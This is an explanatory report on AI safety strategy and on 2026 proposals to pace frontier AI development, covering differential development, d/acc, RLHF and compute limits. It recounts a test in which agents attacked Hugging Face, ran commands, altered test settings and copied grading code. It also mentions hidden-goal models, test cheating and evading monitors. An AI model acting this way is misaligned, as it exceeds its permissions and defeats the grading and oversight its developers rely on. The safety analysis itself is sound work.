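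People who cite this proposal as an alternative to restraint tend to forget that half of it is restraint. The proposal also doesn't settle what to do about AI. Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, such as self-replicating nanotechnology. Someone who thinks superintelligence is the greatest danger could use the same principle to argue for delaying it.

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* distinguishes technologies that make a dangerous product safer, technologies that protect people from it, and substitutes for it. For AI, examples would be, respectively, better training methods, software that is harder to hack, and tools that don't act on their own. *Risk-sensitive innovation*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024), uses low-emission energy as its model of how such a policy can work.

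Sandberg's main argument for protective technology is that when many people decide separately, one developer's mistake is enough for restraint to fail, while one funder's good judgement can be enough for protection to succeed. Suppose ten developers each have a 20% chance of wrongly judging that a dangerous model is safe to release. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If ten funders likewise each have an independent 20% chance of recognising a valuable protective project, the chance that at least one pays for it is also 89%.

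But a protection only helps if people use it. In the 1960s the United States developed electronic locks to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks, were slow to install them, and may have set some of the codes to all zeros.

He thinks a technical fix works best when it acts directly on the cause of a problem, has effects that people can measure without much dispute, and improves an existing technology. Encryption that can withstand quantum computers meets these conditions fairly well, as does finding and repairing software flaws. Alignment, the problem of giving AI systems goals that are safe for humans, meets them poorly. Researchers don't agree on how to test whether a system will still behave well once it is more capable than the people testing it.

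Sandberg's history of bans is also less discouraging for AI restraint than he suggests. He finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when a single authority can decide. Training a frontier model needs such facilities but doesn't meet the other two conditions.

### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has turned these ideas into a broader programme called d/acc, which stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*). He wants people to build technologies that favour defence over attack without giving more power to a central authority. To illustrate, he imagines a pandemic in 2042. Cheap testers detect the virus in the air, buildings already filter their air, and anyone can download instructions for making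 a vaccine. Most people put on a mask when a tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak dies out within two months without compulsion.

Buterin wants protection that works "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'", an assumption the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had to make about themselves. He also rejects slowing technology in general, because he argues that delay has large downsides and that whoever finds a deniable way to cheat will get ahead. He concedes that restraint sometimes works for a while, as it has so far with the spread of nuclear weapons.

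*d/acc* also answers the criticism Buterin found most compelling, which came from people working on AI safety. They argued that if superintelligence may be only about five years away, there isn't time to build all these defences, so someone must also slow the dangerous work. Buterin largely accepted this. He would start by making users, deployers and developers of AI liable for the damage it causes. He would also consider making computer owners liable if an AI takes over their machines, which would give them a strong reason to improve security.

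Even the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration would want a way to impose a pause if liability wasn't enough, although he would prefer not to use it. He would want to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received three signatures every week from major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the signatories could not secretly exempt a favoured company.

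*Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* objects that d/acc relies on a culture in which builders choose defensive projects and admire others who do the same. Incentives shape culture, so this culture may not last. The objection is stronger for AI than for air filters, because a good engineer can earn far more by making models more capable than by defending against them.

### What safety research has received

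Leading developers seldom publish how much of their staff or compute goes to safety. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety, broadly defined. This estimate is weak evidence about companies, which leave much of their work unpublished.

The best-known promise came from OpenAI, which said in July 2023 that it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to a new "superalignment" team over four years. The team aimed to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a human, and then run many copies of it. In May 2024 both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike said the team had struggled to get computing power, and Fortune reported that it had never received the promised 20%.

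Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, safety work's share of its compute would have shrunk, because the promise covered only the compute the company had in 2023. If the total tripled every year, 20% of the original amount would have been about 2% of the total two years later. For safety work to keep up, the promise would need to cover future compute as well.

The plan to use AI for alignment research continued after the team ended. In an early attempt in 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain what each of the 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 does. Only a little over 1,000 of the explanations, about 0.3%, scored well. In 2025 Anthropic built agents to investigate a model it had trained to have a hidden goal. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and combining the results of many attempts raised this to 42%. In an earlier exercise with the same kind of model, three of four human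 teams found the goal.

Current agents are much more capable than the ones in those tests, so they probably speed up a good deal of the work, such as writing code and running experiments. Little public data exists on how much faster alignment research as a whole has become. An agent that cheats on a programming test may also cheat on a test of whether another model is safe, and researchers would find this harder to notice.

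Speeding up all AI research equally may not make AI safer. Suppose that, at today's pace, AI will become dangerous in five years and researchers will need ten to learn how to control it. If AI agents make both capabilities and safety research five times as fast, AI will become dangerous in one year and researchers will learn to control it in two. Safety research would have to speed up more than twice as much as capabilities research to finish first. That might happen if companies gave most of their agents to safety work, but they have strong commercial reasons to give most of them to capabilities work.

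The Safety Index reviewers acknowledged some constructive work, including the filters Anthropic built against biological and chemical weapons, but judged existing efforts to prevent an existential catastrophe "entirely inadequate". They also questioned the heavy reliance on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because finding a problem doesn't prevent it.

### Learning from human feedback

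Some safety research has also made AI more capable, and the clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Leike, wanted to train systems to do things that people can recognise but can't easily define. They showed a person two short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second program, called a reward model, learned to give each clip a score that predicted these choices:

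probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If A scores one point more than B, for example, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The robot then practised by trial and error to raise its score. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which a person made in less than an hour.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 its evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In tasks that required keeping to a given text, the models trained with feedback made things up about half as often as GPT-3. OpenAI used the same approach in ChatGPT.

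Training on human preferences made models both safer and more useful, because a model that misunderstands its instructions is less safe and less useful. When a user asked GPT-3 a question, it often continued with more questions, as a web page might, instead of answering. The training brought out abilities the model already had and turned a research tool into something millions of people would pay for.

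Paul Christiano, who led early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has argued that it did not speed up AI by much, because companies would soon have found another way to make models follow instructions. He also thinks it let researchers move on to harder problems. Critics reply that RLHF helped start the boom that followed ChatGPT but left the central difficulty unsolved, because it rewards whatever people approve of, and a model can earn approval through flattery or by making mistakes that the evaluator doesn't notice. Both sides may be right, because a modest technical contribution can have a large commercial effect if everything else a product needs is already in place.

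### Whether optional safety slows only the careful

Some critics extend the backfire argument from pauses to safety research that no law requires anyone to use. These critics argue that when researchers show that models need another safeguard, careful companies adopt it and slow down, while careless ones ignore it and pull ahead.

The argument holds for some research but not all of it. Suppose a careful company uses 20% of its compute for safeguards and a careless rival uses 5%, leaving 80% and 95% for making models more capable. If researchers discover a new danger, and guarding against it takes another 10%, the careful company is left with 70% and falls further behind. But if they find a way to provide the existing protection with half the compute, the company has 90% and nearly catches up. Research that reduces the compute needed for safeguards therefore helps careful developers even if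 nobody else uses it.

Developers adopted learning from human feedback without any law requiring it because it made their products better, though such methods can also speed up the race. Safeguards that only add cost, like the filter on a coal plant's chimney, are a good reason to regulate but a poor reason to do less research, because a regulator can't require a safeguard that nobody has invented.

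### Whether warnings about AI created its leaders

The harshest charge against people who warn about AI is that they helped create the companies they fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest people to warn about superintelligence, co-founded an institute that organised a conference in 2010. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through that conference. Jaan Tallinn, a major donor to safety research, invested in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round. Open Philanthropy, which also funded safety research, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

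Altman enjoyed provoking Yudkowsky, so his remark is not a sober estimate, but the connections are real. They mattered most in the early years, when few investors took human-level AI seriously. Later, the money came from companies that expected a profit. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI was more than thirty times Open Philanthropy's grant, and Google and Facebook had begun hiring many AI researchers after a 2012 breakthrough in image recognition. Without the warnings, the industry would still exist, but it would probably have grown more slowly at first and had different leaders.

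The warnings are also a reason to found a company only if the listener believes that nobody can stop AI. Altman believed this in 2015, before anyone had seriously tried, and by building AI he made it harder to stop. Anyone who distrusts the current leaders can use the same reasoning. Sutskever, who had helped found OpenAI and had voted to remove Altman, used a version of it in 2024 when he started Safe Superintelligence.

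## The 2026 proposals to pace AI development together

In 2026, many people who had joined AI companies to help careful developers lead began asking for a way to slow the whole industry. They called this pacing, which means controlling when developers may build AI above a given capability, without necessarily stopping them. In the race models, limiting every leading developer does far more good than one company holding back. But rivals would have to agree on the limit, and each would want proof that the others were obeying it.

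In June, Anthropic published research on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. The company called for a way to pause development that outsiders could verify. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had proved AI models to be "tools of global and national strategic consequence". He thought biological risks might soon follow, and that serious risks from AI acting on its own might come shortly after.

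### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and had meant to keep about 1,200 of them isolated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test, more than to steal the answers. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents built on the others' work to run commands on its research computers. They changed the test's settings and copied the private code that graded it.

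Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry should still treat the break-in as a serious warning, because the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Amodei runs Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor, but he said milder incidents had happened there too, and that every developer should act as if the break-in had been its own.

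### A letter from the companies' own staff

In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives the full text. The signatories wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They said competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development, including technical methods and forms of governance.

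Unlike the 2023 letter, this one did not ask anyone to slow down, so people could sign it while disagreeing about whether a slowdown would ever be necessary. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he didn't know whether it would be, but he said having no plan would be negligent. His colleague Leo Gao wrote that companies were in a "deadly race" and had to slow down together to survive. Another OpenAI employee signed while promising to fight any pause that threatened to last forever.

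The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. By one count on 28 July, using approximate staff totals from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz noted that xAI was conspicuously missing.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for over two decades, thought the signatories had still understated the danger by writing that a better future "is not guaranteed". He pointed out that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it, and nobody would start by praising the better commutes it could bring. He also doubted that security measures would work against a machine that could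 improve itself. Mowshowitz agreed that the opening was too soft, but thought vague wording was necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

The letter is some evidence against the futility claim, since many of these people own shares in the companies they want governments to be able to slow. But it is weak evidence, because a company gives up almost nothing by asking for tools. Holden Karnofsky had doubted in February that all of Anthropic's competitors would want a joint stop, and endorsing the letter did not commit any of them to one.

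### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further in September, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He thought a slowdown had made little sense in 2023, because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so he believed an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

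His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuous access to its systems, similar to an employee's. They check that it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Banks sometimes work under supervisors placed inside them in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for anyone else.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei said this would need government support, because some kinds of coordination were "legally challenging".
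3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, so far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step is unilateral, and it doesn't require Anthropic to slow its training. That is consistent with the company's decision in February to withdraw its promise to pause.

According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*).

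On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord on what the White House called "Super Intelligence". The companies were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord supported something like Amodei's first step but left out the second.

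In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pace the frontier more generally. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

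### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had meanwhile suggested a way to define the limits. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported that he wanted developers to use a shared measure called perplexity. Companies first train a language model to predict the next token in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model does this:

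loss = the average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a loss of about 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. Raising that probability to one in three lowers the loss to about 1.10 and the perplexity to 3. Developers could, for example, agree not to train any model to a perplexity below 3 (an invented threshold) until they could monitor its behaviour to an agreed standard. They would have to measure perplexity on the same text and allow for differences in how their models divide text into tokens.

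On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a company proposal. They said it was imperative to keep building smarter AI, but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). The limits would change over time, and developers would have to show they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

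*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on the statement, called this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh if an independent body decides when the safeguards are sufficient. If each company decides for itself, the arrangement looks much like Anthropic's old scaling policy, which Anthropic relaxed a week before its stricter security requirements took effect.

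On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he argued that loss alone was a poor basis for a limit because it doesn't capture what a model learns through reinforcement learning after pretraining.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on Anthropic's overall capability score and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

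Kaplan's second objection was that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without making the model weaker. His third was that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to give models unintended goals. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan suggested also tracking finished models' overall capability, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research.

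### How pacing would work

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed set of options in August, a week after the employees' letter. It thinks the US government could pace American companies immediately, with little preparation, although more preparation would make the rules cheaper and more effective. The simplest option is a temporary stop. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers with existing models, leaving none for training. They could still prepare for the restart by generating training data, and their staff could find ways to run models more efficiently.

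#### Minimum shares of compute

A second option would let some development continue. For example, companies might have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable.

A company could try to evade the first minimum by selling computing power to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and send the data back. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on anything they retain from serving customers.

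The safety minimum has a less obvious loophole. Much research makes models both safer and more capable, so a regulator would struggle to decide which part of a company's work counted as safety. The group proposes making the company publish the code and results, so that if it uses the safety allowance to improve its models, its competitors benefit from work it paid for.

Publication could also make the safety research less useful, because companies might avoid testing their newest methods on this compute for fear of revealing them. The group would let companies keep some work secret if outside auditors approved, and would start with a minimum of about 5% while everyone learned how the system worked.

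Suppose a company now uses half its compute to make models more capable. The rule would cut that share to 5%, a tenth of what it was. The group assumes that the safety research would also help capabilities by the equivalent of up to another 5% of compute, so the effective share might be 10%, a fifth of the original. If the company's total compute tripled every year, 5% of it after two years would equal 45% of the original total, nearly as much as the company used before the rule. Fixed percentages would therefore become much less restrictive over time, which is one reason the group wants the government to measure capabilities and adjust the percentages.

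#### Older models for AI research

Another option is to let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. A company that finished a model in January could sell it in February but could not use it to build a successor until October. This would slow the feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. It would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor, and give the public time to find the model's faults before the company relied on it for research.

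Auditors would have to examine what agents were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Companies could describe AI research as ordinary software engineering or product testing. They might also train an old model on a new one's answers, unless the rule treated the result as a new model. The group would like exceptions for safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exceptions if companies abused them.

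People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development have less reason to oppose this rule, because the rule will change little if they are right.

#### A ceiling on risk

In the long run, the group would prefer to limit the danger directly. Several outside assessors would work inside each company and estimate the chance that its operations over a coming period would cause a catastrophe. The government would average their estimates and require the company to keep that average below a maximum.

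As an illustration, the group suggests an average catastrophe risk of about 1% per month for each of three companies. Over 17 months, three companies running that risk would have a 40% chance of at least one catastrophe (1 − 0.99⁵¹). American aviation regulators accept only a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group admits that 1% is enormous, and that keeping the risk that low might be extremely difficult.

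A risk ceiling would reward precautions as well as delay. If companies could run a safer kind of model that needed ten times as much compute, they would have a reason to agree to use it, because it would lower each company's estimated risk. But the estimates depend on judgement, and companies would press assessors to lower them. A government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked, which seems plausible after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. A rule about shares of compute would be harder to abuse in these ways, because an auditor can compare a company's records with the required percentage.

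The group is confident that aggressive pacing should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to start sooner.

### Who would check

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors embedded in the companies would be enough for rules within the United States. If the penalties were severe, the government might need only to interview staff and protect whistleblowers, because thousands of people would know how a large company really used its compute, and any of them could report it.

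First, everyone would need to agree on which activities count towards the limit. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects to get round it. The safest definition would count everything an AI company does, but that would leave no allowance for safety research or serving customers. They propose a narrower definition that errs towards counting too much, because a harmless project that uses up part of the allowance does less damage than a dangerous one that escapes the limit.

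Anthropic has begun publishing some relevant figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. Outside evaluators are supposed to monitor these figures, but their first experience shows that they may be able to tell the public little.

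METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on far more access than outsiders usually get. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a good reason, but it means that competitors have to trust METR about much of what it found. A voluntary agreement among rivals depends more on what they can see for themselves than government regulation does, because a government auditor could keep its evidence secret and still impose a fine.

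Verification is harder between countries because a government has more ways to cheat than a company does. It could interfere with equipment, for example, or hide chips from inspectors. The AI Futures Project suggests using devices to monitor data-centre networks and modifying existing chips so that they can run models but not train them. Both methods need more development, and until they are ready, each country might have to switch off most of its advanced chips to convince the other that it wasn't training anything.

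An agreement that lasted for years would also create a large compute overhang, because both countries could immediately use their idle chips if it collapsed. The group has proposed a deterrent it calls mutually assured compute destruction, in which each side could destroy the other's computing power if the agreement collapsed. This would make breaking the agreement less attractive, but a false alarm could be very expensive.

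Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends starting a United Nations process to design verification before the next major advance in AI. The process would draw on decades of arms control, including agreements between governments that didn't trust each other.

### A treaty without inspectors

Countries agreed to ban biological weapons without agreeing on how to check compliance. In 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its biological weapons, without waiting for the Soviet Union. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promised never to develop, produce or stockpile such weapons, but the treaty did not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

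The Soviet Union helped negotiate the treaty and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions but little proof until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

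In this case only one side held back, and the less careful country gained a large lead. The lead gave it little advantage, because the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and American officials had decided that biological weapons were of limited military use. A country that secretly continued to develop AI during a pause might gain far more, and 14 years would be much too long to wait for a defector to reveal it.

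Hiding an AI programme might also be harder in some ways than hiding a biological weapons programme. A weapons laboratory can look much like one that makes vaccines, and it doesn't need to be very large. A frontier data centre needs as much electricity as a city and many thousands of chips, which only a few companies can make. Inspectors could therefore find most large sites, though they would still have to establish what the chips were being used for.

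Members of the treaty tried to add inspections in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose American companies' secrets. AI developers already worry that METR's reports could expose theirs. Such questions are easier to settle before a country signs than after it has the agreement it wanted.

### The opposition

China has called the American proposals a Cold War tactic, and Amodei's plans give it some reason to. He wants democracies to coordinate first, then approach China while keeping their controls on chips, and he presents pacing as a way to gain time without losing America's lead. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* had already made the comparison about his June essay, because he framed cooperation as an alliance of democracies that would wall themselves off from autocracies.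 A Chinese official could reasonably ask why a country should accept a limit that would keep it in second place. Keeping the chip controls may therefore make the third step of Amodei's plan harder.

Some people in the technology industry reject pacing outright. Mowshowitz describes critics who see any preparation for a slowdown as a step towards international tyranny, or who dismiss the idea as a delusion or a way to make money. Even some supporters fear that regulators would keep inventing conditions that nobody could meet. An agreement could guard against this by setting an end date or stating in advance what evidence would lift a limit, but with a definite end date, a determined company would know how long it had to wait.

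Others suspect that the leading companies want to exclude their rivals. Karpf agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it. He objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and particularly to giving Amodei so much power over the rules.

How far pacing would protect the leading companies depends on its design. A ceiling on capability stops the leader first and lets followers catch up, so it hurts the leader most. A limit on the share of compute used for research favours the leader. If one company has ten times as much compute as another, a 5% limit still allows it ten times as much compute for research, and the smaller company can no longer catch up by devoting a larger share of its resources to research. Audits also cost small companies proportionally more. A start-up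 therefore has more reason to fear the AI Futures Project's minimum shares than OpenAI's proposed limits.

Competition law is the most immediate obstacle to an agreement between companies. In the United States, rivals who agree to produce less can face large fines, and the people responsible can go to prison. Good intentions may not protect them. In 1978 an engineers' association argued before the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court ruled that an association can't justify a restriction by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. Developers who agreed to delay their next models for safety reasons would be making a similar argument.

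Developers could adopt similar limits individually, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan. Similar behaviour isn't illegal by itself, but a court might infer a secret agreement if executives had discussed the limits with one another. Congress could remove this legal risk by passing an exemption or imposing the limits itself.

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett, anticipated some of these choices. It proposed that if a developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer would stop certain work and others would stop related work until adequate precautions were in place. Companies could do this under public pressure, by contract, through a shared auditor, or because a law required it. A law would take the longest to arrange, but it is the only option that would reliably bind an unwilling company.

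### The position in early December

By early December the companies and governments had agreed on several kinds of oversight, but on no limit to development.

| Measure | Status | Would it slow development? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Under way, voluntary | Not directly |
| White House accord with six companies | Signed in September, not legally binding | No |
| US–China hotline for AI incidents | Announced in September | No |
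| Shared limits based partly on loss | Proposed by OpenAI; Anthropic wants other measures too | Yes, if strict |
| Amodei's five-part federal law | Outline only | Yes, if passed |

The hotline resulted from a Chinese state visit to Washington, and Amodei welcomed it. It is a modest achievement, but a government that can use it to report an accident without admitting to an attack is less likely to start a conflict by mistake. The hotline might also lead to talks about verification.

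No leading developer has announced a lasting slowdown. According to Mowshowitz, Altman said on a podcast after the break-in that OpenAI had stopped some of its work to deal with the problem. But in November, both OpenAI and Anthropic released more capable models. Anthropic says it expects its published figures would shift if developers coordinated on pacing, which suggests it has not yet made the changes that pacing would require.

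The measurements don't show a slowdown either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated for METR the length of tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. That length has been doubling about every 3.6 months, which would mean a tenfold increase in a year. Some of the models they tested were well into development before anyone proposed pacing, so a small slowdown might not show up for several months.

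According to Michael Parekh, Axios reported in late November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most capable models. They were debating whether to keep such models for internal use or stop training new ones. Keeping a model internal would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but the company's researchers could still use it to build the next one.
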